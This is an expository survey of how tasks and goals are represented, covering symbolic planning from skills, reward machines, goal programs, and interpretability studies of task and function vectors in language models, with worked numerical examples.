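Konidaris argued that a general agent has to build its own abstractions. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) describes how it could do so for planning. The method is for a robot that already has skills, such as driving to the counter. Each skill consists of a policy that runs the motors, a set of states in which the skill can start, and a condition for stopping. A symbol is a name for a set of detailed states and a test for whether the robot is in one of them.

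Which symbols does the robot need in order to know whether a sequence of skills will work? Suppose the robot that fetches oranges moves along a ten-metre line, with the counter near the nine-metre mark. Its state consists of its position x and whether its gripper is empty. Whenever the gripper is empty, the orange is on the counter. The robot has two skills:

- Driving can start anywhere. It ends with x between 8.9 and 9.1 and leaves the gripper as it was.
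- Grasping can start only if x is between 8.8 and 9.3 and the gripper is empty.

The robot is somewhere between x = 2 and x = 4 with an empty gripper, and wants to drive and then grasp.

1. Driving can start from every state the robot might be in.
2. Driving overwrites x, so the old restriction on x no longer applies, but the gripper is still empty. The robot must now be in the set "x between 8.9 and 9.1, gripper empty".
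3. Grasping can start from every state in that set, so the plan will work.

Let Z be the set of possible starting states, I₁ and I₂ the sets in which skills o₁ and o₂ can start, and Im(Z, o₁) the set of states that o₁ may lead to from Z. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂.

A plan can fail even when the positions where driving may end overlap with those from which the robot can grasp. If driving could end anywhere between 8.6 and 9.1, for example, the robot might stop too far away to grasp. For such cases, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets with probability distributions, so that the robot can estimate a plan's chance of success and its expected reward.

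A longer plan needs the same check at every step, so the robot can evaluate any plan if it can express where each skill can start and where it leads. It can't evaluate every plan with less information, because a plan is executable exactly when it passes all these checks, and any other correct test must make the same distinctions.

In the example, three symbols are enough: "x between 8.9 and 9.1", "gripper empty" and "orange in gripper". Driving makes the first true. Grasping requires the first two to be true, then makes the second false and the third true. Whatever a rule doesn't mention stays the same, much as McCarthy and Hayes suggested for the frame problem. A planner can apply these rules without using the value of x.

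Konidaris and colleagues show how skills can shorten the description of a task, using the example of a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The world may be a small grid, a large grid or a real room where the robot uses a camera and motors. Once the robot has skills for approaching, picking up and unlocking, four yes-or-no facts, with at most 16 combinations, are enough in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

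Some skills don't allow such short rules. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room from each door, so the robot needs a separate skill for each one. A skill that sent every starting state to its own arbitrary destination would have no useful summary. Even for well-behaved skills, the description can in the worst case be exponentially larger than the number of skills.

### Symbols without human names

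The four facts about the key and lock happen to be easy to put into English, but the proof doesn't require this. A planner would do equally well with "symbol 17", which might stand for a set defined by a mixture of joint angles and distances that no language has a word for.

The paper's own examples needed extra work to make the symbols readable. In a simulated playroom, which the agent senses through 33 continuous measurements, an ordinary planner solved the resulting symbolic problem in milliseconds. The researchers constructed those symbols by hand and used decision trees as the tests to make them legible. In another example, a robot learned its symbols from 3D scans, map locations and joint angles. The researchers drew one of these symbols and named it after looking at the picture. It meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before reaching for a bottle.

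The vocabulary also changes with the robot's abilities. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) notes that adding skills must produce a new representation. The paper proposes a loop in which the agent learns skills, builds symbols for them, then learns further skills in the simplified problem. Skills and states become more abstract with each repetition, and someone who had learned to read one level would have to start again at the next. *Learning Portable Representations* criticises the learned symbols for being tied to the current task.

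*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts from conditions that people have named, such as HandEmpty(robot) and Grasped(robot, stick), and learns skills that bring them about. This keeps the names, but someone has to choose them. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both symbols and skills from raw demonstrations, so whoever reads the result presumably has to name the symbols.

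All these methods describe well what actions do, but they don't explain why a goal is worth reaching or which goal the user had in mind. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill that can start only in the goal states, and somebody has to specify those states.

### Reward machines

A reward machine specifies what counts as success when that depends on what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of stages, u₀ is the first stage and F is a set of endings. The function δᵤ gives the next stage from the current one and the events the agent has just detected, and δᵣ gives the reward function for each stage.

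The running example is an agent that must get coffee and deliver it to an office. The simplest machine for this task has three states.

| Present state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | Agent reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | Agent reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Finished | None | None | None |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. If the agent visits the office, then the coffee and then the office again, it receives 0, 0 and 1. An MDP whose states record only the agent's location can't assign different rewards to the same step into the office, because its reward may not depend on the past. Pairing each location with a state of the machine solves this problem.

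A feature list for this task would include the coffee and the office, but not their order or whether the agent should visit them at all. The machine specifies both, and with a chain of six states it could also specify any one of the 120 orders in which Shah and colleagues' agent might visit five spheres.

People can extend a machine without rewriting it, which is a modest form of McCarthy's elaboration tolerance. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' full example, the building contains decorations that break if the agent steps on them. Two more arrows, one from each unfinished state, end the task without reward when a decoration breaks.

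The machines were meant to speed up learning. Most programs that learn from reward treat the reward function as a black box, even though in most applications a person wrote it and could give it to the agent. An agent with access to the machine can learn more from each step. For example, when it enters the office without coffee, it can compute that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that such methods learned from fewer examples and found better policies. They didn't set out to test whether people understand the machines.

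A reward machine has a finite number of states. It can count three deliveries by using extra states, but it can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't express a rule such as "deliver exactly as many letters as coffees" unless someone sets a maximum. It also specifies only what earns reward, not how the agent should move or what its actions do.

### Games that people invented, as programs

A researcher invented the coffee task, and people's own goals can be stranger. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each person to invent a single-player game. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a small programming language based on PDDL, the standard format for planning problems.

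Every program has a section on how to play and another on scoring, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a ball so that it hits a wall, and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. The program has to specify that the throw, the hit and the catch or touch happen in that order. Someone can run the program on a recording of play to get a score.

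The programs had many parts in common. The five most frequent structures accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People asked the player to throw balls and stack blocks. A few asked the player to throw blocks, but nobody asked the player to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that writes new games. It scores a program g by

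f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) is a list of 89 measurements, such as the program's size and whether any part is redundant, and θ contains their weights. The researchers fitted the weights so that the real games scored higher than versions they had randomly damaged. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined programs, keeping the best one it found for each of many kinds of game.

A hundred people gave 892 evaluations of a mixture of human-made and generated games. Generated games of the same kind as some human-made game did not differ significantly from the human-made ones on any of seven qualities, including how fun and human-like they were. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented were rated harder to understand, less fun and less human-like.

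Real games and similar generated ones could still differ in human-likeness, even though the measured difference was not significant. The estimated gap was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.7, half the 1.40 gap between the real games and the unfamiliar kinds. The raters also agreed rather little with one another. They gave opinions about games, so their ratings don't show whether a person who reads a program could work out what it rewards.

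In one of the generated games, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks. The score is the number of correct stacks minus four times the number of golf balls in the bin, so a player who builds two stacks and lands three balls gets 2 − 12 = −10. Anyone who reads the instructions and the scoring together can see that the player loses points for landing balls in the bin, and can fix the mistake by changing a sign. The same mistake in the weights of a neural network would be much harder to find.

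Some goals are hard to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues expect that their translations lost some of what people meant, and they aren't sure how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. One of their suggestions is to use a probability distribution over several programs. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue more broadly that the usual view that every goal amounts to maximising future reward seems insufficient for people who have to specify goals to machines.

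### Ordinary language as the representation

Someone has to design the language that programs are written in. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) used English instead in *Learning with Latent Language*. They wanted a system that could learn a new task from a few examples by finding a sentence that describes it.

First, a neural network f learns from many tasks that come with descriptions. Given an input x and a description w, it predicts the output. A second network learns to propose descriptions from examples. When a new task arrives without a description, the second network proposes several, and the system keeps the one that minimises

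Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; w), yⱼ),

the total error on the examples. It then uses this sentence for new inputs.

Suppose the examples are sun → sunn, map → mapp and bed → bedd. "Double the last letter" and "double the last consonant" both fit. The two rules give different answers for "tea", which a person can see by reading them. A system that stored the task as a list of numbers would also have to pick one rule, but nobody could tell which by reading the numbers.

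Andreas and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, the system saw four pictures that shared some property, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and decided whether a fifth picture had it too. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. In the second, it saw five edited words and had to edit a sixth, and it got 76% exactly right, against 62%. In the third, it hunted for treasure that always lay in the same position relative to some landmark. It found good behaviour faster by trying out sentences than by making random moves, since most sentences described something sensible to do.

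The results are less encouraging for someone who wants to read the task. On the pictures, the system often answered correctly even though the descriptions it chose rarely matched the true ones. Sometimes the two descriptions meant the same thing, and sometimes part of the true description was enough. For one set of pictures, the system only had to recognise that the shared property involved a circle. It did better when the researchers gave it the true description (78%), so its own descriptions were missing some useful information. On the word edits, its descriptions worked better than those written by people (80% against 75% on the validation tasks), partly because some people had written that they had no idea what the rule was.

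Everything the system has learned about the new task passes through the sentence, so the sentence affects the system's behaviour as well as describing it. But what the words mean in practice depends on f, a neural network that may respond to "circle" in ways a reader wouldn't expect. In the treasure hunt, the system also kept adjusting the network after choosing a sentence. This improved its results, but the sentence might no longer describe what the agent did.

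### Teaching a task by instruction

In interactive task learning, unlike in Andreas and colleagues' method, a person explains the new task, usually in several steps, and the learner can ask questions. John Laird's group at the University of Michigan built a system called Rosie that learns simple games and puzzles this way, including tic-tac-toe. The teacher explains the legal moves and the goal in restricted English, and Rosie turns the explanation into symbolic knowledge that it uses to play.

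This revives McCarthy's hope for the advice taker, that people could instruct a program without knowing its code. Conversation can also let a robot fill gaps in a task description. If someone tells the robot to bring the orange and there are two, it can ask which one. But it can only ask about gaps it notices. It has no reason to ask whether a user who wants coffee also wants the decorations left intact, unless something has made it consider the decorations.

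### Programs drafted by language models

Davidson and colleagues translated their 98 games by hand, but a language model wrote the first drafts for a later collection of 394 goals. The later collection comes from *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), in which people launched a ball around a two-dimensional scene with bins, conveyor belts and portals, and invented goals for it. Each person described a goal in words, assigned points to its parts, and recorded and scored at least six of their own attempts.

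Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model well behind the current ones, turned the descriptions into programs. A parser checked the grammar, and the recorded attempts helped to check the meaning, since a correct program should give them the same scores as the person who invented the goal. The researchers then reviewed the translations and corrected any errors. They don't report how many needed correcting, so the work shows that a model can save people labour, but not how reliable its unchecked drafts are.

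A draft could go wrong on one of the goals, which gives the player 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box the ball breaks. The language has one operator for things that happen at any time during the shot and another for things that are true at the end. Breaking a box needs the first operator, and landing the ball in the basket needs the second. A draft that used the first operator for the basket would award 10 points to a ball that goes in and bounces out. It would still parse and look plausible, and it would match all six recorded attempts if the ball never bounced out in any of them.

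A shot in this game has 100 possible strengths and 360 possible angles, so a computer can simulate all 36,000 combinations and list those on which two candidate programs disagree. The person who invented the goal then needs to judge only one of those shots to settle which program is right. Davidson and colleagues simulated every shot for a different purpose. They used the resulting scores to guess which of several goals a person had been pursuing, and did clearly better than chance with up to eight candidate goals.

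Robots in the physical world have too many possible behaviours to list. *InterEvolve* (2026) studies humanoid robots that move about and handle objects. It divides their reward programs into stages, each with its own reward code and completion condition, which makes the programs easier to revise. An edit can change a single constant, such as a target height, or replace upward motion of an object with horizontal motion. The search runs each edited program and evaluates the outcome.

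### Which mistakes a test will find

A readable program can still misstate what somebody wanted. The usual reply is that people can run it, see what goes wrong and correct it, but this works better for some mistakes than others. For example, a planning rule for opening a door might require the door to be closed and unlocked, and have the effect that it is no longer closed.

| Mistake | What the planner does | Does running the plan reveal it? |
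|---|---|---|
| The rule omits "unlocked" | Plans to open locked doors | Yes, when the door doesn't open |
| The rule also requires the light to be on | Never opens a door in the dark | No, because the robot never tries |
| The goal names the wrong door | Opens the wrong door | Only if someone compares the result with the request |

The reply refers to the first kind of mistake. The second makes the robot less capable without causing a visible failure, and a person is more likely to find it by reading the rule than by watching the robot. The third counts as success by the program's own criteria, so someone who knows what was intended has to check the program, however good the language models that write such programs become.

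The other half of the objection concerns perception. A reward machine needs what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a labelling function, which determines from each step whether an event such as "coffee" has occurred. In their grid world, this function only has to look up the agent's location. On a robot with a camera, it would usually be a neural network. If that network also labels tea as "coffee", the reward machine will still be readable as a task about coffee, but an agent will learn to deliver tea if tea is closer.

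Such errors add up over a long task. If a task has six events and the detector recognises each with probability 0.95, independently and with only one chance at each, it will recognise all six in about 74% of correct performances (0.95⁶).

Even so, dividing perception into named events makes it easier to check. People can collect pictures of coffee, tea and empty cups and measure how often the detector is right, without running the whole task. A symbol that a robot has built from its skills may have no such name to check against, but people can still test it by putting the robot in a state that the symbol covers and seeing whether the skill works.

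Neither kind of check covers what an agent has learned from the reward. A reader can follow the choices of a planner that works directly from a readable description, but a network trained with a readable reward program may not contain anything like that program. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and very simple, but the agent still ran past the coin.

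## Task representations found inside trained networks

A readable reward doesn't establish what task a network has learned, so researchers have to examine the network itself. Language models are a convenient place to start because the same model can translate words, name capital cities or find opposites depending on its prompt. Something in the model's activity must therefore differ between these tasks.

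### In-context learning and causal intervention

In-context learning is a language model's performing a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose the prompt is

hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →

A capable model continues with "light". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to derive the task from the three pairs.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads collect information from earlier tokens and add their outputs to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token, here an arrow, into a probability for every possible next token. Information about the task therefore has to reach the arrow's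 hidden state before the model can answer.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the task from a network's hidden state. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the task, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal intervention, changing the network's activity while it runs and measuring how the output changes. They can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), replace it with activity recorded from another prompt (patching), or add a vector to it.

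### Extracting a task vector

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson patched the hidden state of a single token. For antonyms, the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt above and record the hidden state of the last arrow in a middle layer. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on a new prompt without examples, such as "big →".
3. In the same layer, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector.
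4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model outputs "small".

The word "dark" in the first prompt is only a placeholder. If the vector carried the answer to that prompt, the model would output "light". The later layers can still get the word "big" from its own token. Researchers try several layers and keep the one that works best.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Llama-13B, an early open model, with five kinds of simple task. Without examples, the model got 10% of the answers right on average. Adding a task vector raised this to 72%, compared with 82% for a prompt with four examples and no vector. So one hidden state can provide much of the benefit of several examples.

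### Building a function vector from attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that carry a representation of the task. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task, writing ā(ℓ, j) for the average of head j in layer ℓ.

They then used causal mediation analysis to find out which heads matter. They took prompts whose examples don't demonstrate the task, such as "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →", and ran the model on each one twice, once normally and once with a single head's output replaced by its average from prompts that do demonstrate the task. The head's average indirect effect is the average increase in the probability of the correct answer when its output is replaced.

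Suppose the model gives "light" a probability of 5% on the scrambled prompt. The numbers below are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries instead of two.

| Head | Probability of "light" with the head replaced | Effect | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 points | (0.8, 0.1) |
| 2 | 15% | 10 points | (0.3, 0.5) |
| 3 | 5% | None | (0.9, 0.9) |

Head 3 has the largest output but no effect, so it is left out. If A is the set of selected heads, the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

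v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), for all (ℓ, j) in A.

Here v = (0.8, 0.1) + (0.3, 0.5) = (1.1, 0.6). To use it, researchers add it to the last token's hidden state h in a new prompt:

h′ = h + v.

If the hidden state for "big →" is (2.0, −1.0), adding the function vector (1.1, 0.6) changes it to (3.1, −0.4), and the remaining layers continue from there. A task vector would replace the original hidden state instead of being added to it.

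Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the same steps to models that take images as well as text. Each task was a relation, such as "above" or "left of", and the model had to name the object that stood in that relation to another. The vectors improved accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and combinations of them solved analogies with relations that the researchers hadn't extracted. After further training, the vectors worked better than examples in the prompt, but training a vector to give correct answers may make it less informative about how the model originally represented the relation. The models were also poor at the task to begin with, and the better one was right only 27% of the time on artificial images when given four examples.

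### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong and colleagues proposed that a task vector works like a single example, formed by mixing the examples in the original prompt. This would limit what the vector can do.

They derived the limit for a simplified transformer that represents words as vectors and estimates a matrix W that turns each input x into its output y. From one mixed example (p, q), the estimate is

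W = q pᵀ, up to a constant.

For any input x, Wx = q(p · x). Since p · x is a single number, every output is a multiple of the vector q.

Some tasks work in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, which maps a to A and A to a. For such a task, the matrix must satisfy y = Wx and x = Wy. Both x and y are then multiples of q, so y = cx for some number c. Substituting gives x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore handle a two-way task only if each output equals its input or the negative of its input.

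Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B, using ten examples.

| Task | Correct with examples | Correct with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% |
| French to English | 82% | 70% |
| Both directions | 54% | 35% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
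| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the two-way letter task, the vector usually produced the correct letter but not reliably the correct case. The theory predicts two exceptions among two-way tasks: copying, and antonyms if a word's opposite is roughly its negative. Antonyms, the usual demonstration of task vectors, are therefore one of the few two-way tasks that suit them.

The proof covers a much simpler network than Llama, but it correctly predicted both the failure and the exceptions. The letter results are the clearest evidence, because the model solved that task perfectly from examples, whereas it struggled with two-way translation even without a vector. In a prompt with four examples, inserting a vector at each arrow raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 67% to 73%, compared with 70% for a single vector.

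### Representations that form just before the answer

The standard method records activity only at the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also examined other tokens. Each example in their prompts had a question line, such as "Q: Germany", and an answer line, such as "A: Berlin". They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models.

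Researchers tested whether a probe could identify which of 14 simple tasks a prompt contained from the hidden state at each "Q", "A", colon and line break. They also tested whether each of these hidden states could make the model perform the task in a prompt without examples.

Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probe almost always identified the task correctly at every kind of token. Differences in wording between tasks may have helped, but the probe remained accurate on tasks that shared a vocabulary. The hidden states, however, mostly transferred the task only when taken from the colon just before an answer. Elsewhere, the transferred accuracy was close to zero for most tasks. A probe that identifies the task at some point in a prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has a representation there that can start the task.

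More examples improved the transferred accuracy for 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned to count from examples, but even with 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may require intermediate steps that no single hidden state contains.

Tasks with several parts also transferred poorly. Suppose the model must give the opposite of a word and then the capital of a country, turning "hot, France" into "cold, Paris". A vector from the colon often produced only the first answer. Representations of later parts formed at the commas between answers, though patching the commas alone didn't fully restore those parts.

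Li and colleagues changed one token and one layer at a time, so methods that change several together may transfer more. Their results still make it unlikely that people could read a model's whole task from one hidden state. People would have to record several hidden states at the right moments.

### Finding a negation and what it applies to

A robot told "don't touch the pan" has to know which words "don't" negates. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, split this problem into two tasks, finding the negation ("not" in "I do not call customer service often") and finding its scope ("call customer service often"). They tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B on sentences from online reviews, with ten examples in each prompt.

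The models could give the scope by copying its words, putting brackets around them in the sentence, giving only its last word, or marking each token 0 or 1.

| Task and format | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the negation | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Copy the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Bracket the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give its last word | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| Mark tokens 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Yanaka and Yamamoto then tried task and function vectors, testing each only on sentences the model had handled correctly when given examples. They left out the 0-or-1 format, which neither model could do. The vectors reached about 90% on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3-4B for finding the negation, but between 0% and 50% for scope, depending on the format and method.

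Longer answers probably explain some of this difference, since vectors also lose their effect over several outputs in Li and colleagues' experiments. But length can't explain why the models did so badly at giving only the last word. If a model had a single representation of scope that it could use for any answer, its accuracy should depend less on the answer's format. A simple baseline also got 64.7% of the sentences right for finding the negation, which makes the models' good results on that task less impressive.

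### Attention heads that name the task

People cannot read a task vector directly, but some attention heads produce something close to a name for the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found these heads using the logit lens. A language model has a matrix that converts its final hidden state into a score for every word. The logit lens applies that matrix to earlier activity, in this case the output of one head, and lists the highest-scoring words.

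On antonym prompts, some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words such as "opposite" and "reverse". One head produced "cities" and "towns" when the model had to name a capital city, and "companies" when it had to name a product's maker. The researchers called a head a lexical task head if its top ten words included at least one from a prepared list on at least 10% of the prompts for a task.

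Yang and colleagues used 17 simple tasks to compare instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Earlier work had found that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different heads, so the lexical heads seem to carry a more general signal.

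They also tested whether the heads affect the answer by recording the heads' average outputs, scaling them up and inserting them into prompts that gave no task, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. When the heads' outputs were stronger, other heads that retrieve facts gave more weight to the correct answer.

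This helps explain some mistakes. In one prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to complete "Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The second example was ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Examples like this weakened the heads for naming makers and strengthened those for naming countries. Someone who saw both sets of words could identify the ambiguity and choose a better example.

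The method favours tasks that a single word can describe. Choosing its word lists takes some judgement, although lists written by language models picked out similar heads. It also finds only representations that translate into words. For tasks where the heads recovered only 10% of performance, the network must represent most of the task in some other way.

### Separating activity into features

Sparse autoencoders look for readable parts without starting from a list of words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

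h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

so that most strengths are zero. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can reconstruct it with strengths 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The third can do it alone with strength 5, so the penalty favours that solution. People then look at the texts in which a feature is active and try to name it.

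Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study in-context learning. According to Yang and colleagues, the features fell into two groups, one that detects a task and one that executes it. In the antonym prompt, a detection feature would respond to "hot" and "cold" being opposites, and an execution feature would help produce the opposite of "dark". The lexical task heads and the heads that retrieve answers show a similar division. Finding a detection feature for a task therefore doesn't mean that the model is about to perform it.

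As with disentangled codes, the training objective does not require the features to match human concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists several problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features are never active, some are duplicates, and sometimes one concept is split among several features. Training again from a different random starting point can also produce different features.

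Other researchers use a language model to describe internal activity in whole sentences. A sentence could explain much more about a task than the word "opposite" does. But, as in Lipton's example of the game player, the description may be plausible without being faithful. The describing model might infer the task from words it recovers from the activity and leave out how the model being described uses them. Yang and colleagues note that some critics consider current tests of these methods' faithfulness inadequate.

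### Mixtures of known tasks

A prompt may fit several tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), Yan, Yang and Zhong studied how a network represents this uncertainty. They trained small transformers on artificial data, so they could calculate exactly how likely each task was. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die was used.

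A version with two dice shows the calculation. Die A lands on six half the time, die B is fair, and both are equally likely at first. After two sixes, the probability that the die is A is

(1/2)² / ((1/2)² + (1/6)²) = 0.9.

Yan and colleagues define a die's task vector θ as the average hidden state after many rolls of that die, minus the overall average. They found that hidden states were approximately

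overall average + Σ βₖθₖ + a part for the latest roll,

where the weights βₖ add up to 1 and closely match the probabilities of the dice. In the two-dice version, the weights after two sixes should be about 0.9 and 0.1. When the researchers changed the weights, the network's predictions moved towards those for the new mixture. So anyone who has the task vectors can estimate how the network divides its predictions between the known tasks.

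This doesn't work for a die that wasn't in the training data. Networks trained on enough different dice could still predict its rolls by using how often each number had come up. They stored these frequencies in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. When the researchers removed the directions for known dice, the network lost all the benefit of earlier rolls on those dice but only 12% of it on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 4% of the benefit on known dice and 96% on new ones. A person who inspected only the known task vectors would therefore miss most of the network's information about a new task.

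Yan and colleagues saw similar patterns in pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three invented characters. The weight on the correct character rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The researchers didn't change these weights in the pretrained models, so the evidence that the models use them is weaker.

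### A task without a compact summary

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a string of 20 balanced brackets among random digits. They chose this task because the network's hidden states might not reduce the string to a compact summary. A person can check whether brackets balance by counting how many are still open. After seven brackets, this count can only be 1, 3, 5 or 7, but 35 different sequences of seven brackets could begin a balanced string.

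The network's hidden states tracked the whole sequence. The count explained only 16% to 42% of the variation in the hidden states, while the full sequence explained about 97%. Averaging the hidden states could not produce a useful task vector here because they still depended on the details of earlier inputs. A task may therefore have a short, readable description even though the network represents it quite differently.

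### Testing a network with a known task layer

Researchers who study language models rarely know in advance where a task representation is. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a small network with a layer built to represent the task. The network predicts facts about 350 animals. Each task is to predict one of 36 classes of facts, such as an animal's category, and the task layer controls which class the network should report.

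The researchers switched off different combinations of units in this layer and measured accuracy. They described each combination by a mask, which records whether each unit is on or off, and gave the mask a probability proportional to

accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

Suppose the layer has two units. Accuracy is 95% whenever the first is on and 50% whenever it is off, and the second makes no difference. The four masks then have these probabilities:

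| First unit | Second unit | Accuracy | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 95% | 19 | 0.475 |
| On | Off | 95% | 19 | 0.475 |
| Off | On | 50% | 1 | 0.025 |
| Off | Off | 50% | 1 | 0.025 |

The first unit is on with probability 0.95, and the second with probability 0.5. Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as 1 minus the entropy of this probability, measured in bits. Entropy is greatest when both outcomes are equally likely, so the second unit has an importance of 0. The first has an importance of about 0.71.

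In the real network, a unit's importance correlated with its activity (r = 0.661), but many highly active units had little importance. This supports Lampinen and colleagues' warning about judging features by their prominence. The units also worked fairly independently, since accounting for their interactions reduced the entropy by less than 5%. That is encouraging for studying units one at a time, but this small network may be unusually simple. The method shows which units a task needs, but not what they mean. Since d units have 2ᵈ masks, larger layers require approximations.

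### Trying to change a game-playing agent's goal

If an agent had a separate representation of its goal, people might be able to read it and replace it. Researchers looked for such a representation in a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-style game. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools.

Researchers trained probes on an agent's internal activations to predict what it would do next in a game, such as which item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's view of the game. The activations therefore gave no evidence of a goal that the agent's surroundings didn't already suggest. Inserting the directions the probes had found into the activations also failed to make the agent pursue a different goal.

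The researchers then trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches. They transferred only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new goal. Transferring weights for two goals usually made it pursue both.

The researchers thought these weights probably control reflexes tied to particular goals, and they found no general planner that could accept any goal. It is also unclear how much people can learn about the original agent from the transferred weights, because extra training can create a new habit as well as strengthen an old one. The same weights tended to change when the researchers repeated the training, so their location is probably not random. But people still can't tell from these weights what the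 agent will do in a new situation, so they can't use them to predict goal misgeneralisation.

### Does a vector that triggers a task explain it?

If adding a vector to a model's activity makes it perform a task, that pattern of activity can be enough to start the task, given the rest of the network. This doesn't show that the model always needs the pattern, or how the later layers turn "big" into "small". Most of that procedure is in the model's weights.

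The researchers who chose the examples also name the vector. Suppose they extract a vector from "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt: Cairo" and call it the capital-city vector. All three capitals are also their countries' largest cities, so the model might have represented either task, and a lexical task head that gives "cities" fits both. Inserting the vector into "Australia:" would help to distinguish the tasks, since the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney. But the researchers would then be learning about the task from the model's answers, as they would if they tested the model without looking inside it.

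Vectors are still useful for such experiments because researchers can use them to move a task between prompts and find out where it stops working. This exposed the failure on the two-way letter task, but the explanation came from a mathematical model of how the vector forms and from tests of that model's predictions. Researchers could not have found it by inspecting the vector.

Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people understand them, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of this research. The models discussed here have at most 27 billion parameters, and most of their tasks can be answered with a word or short phrase. Current systems can work for hours on software projects, during which the task may change many times.

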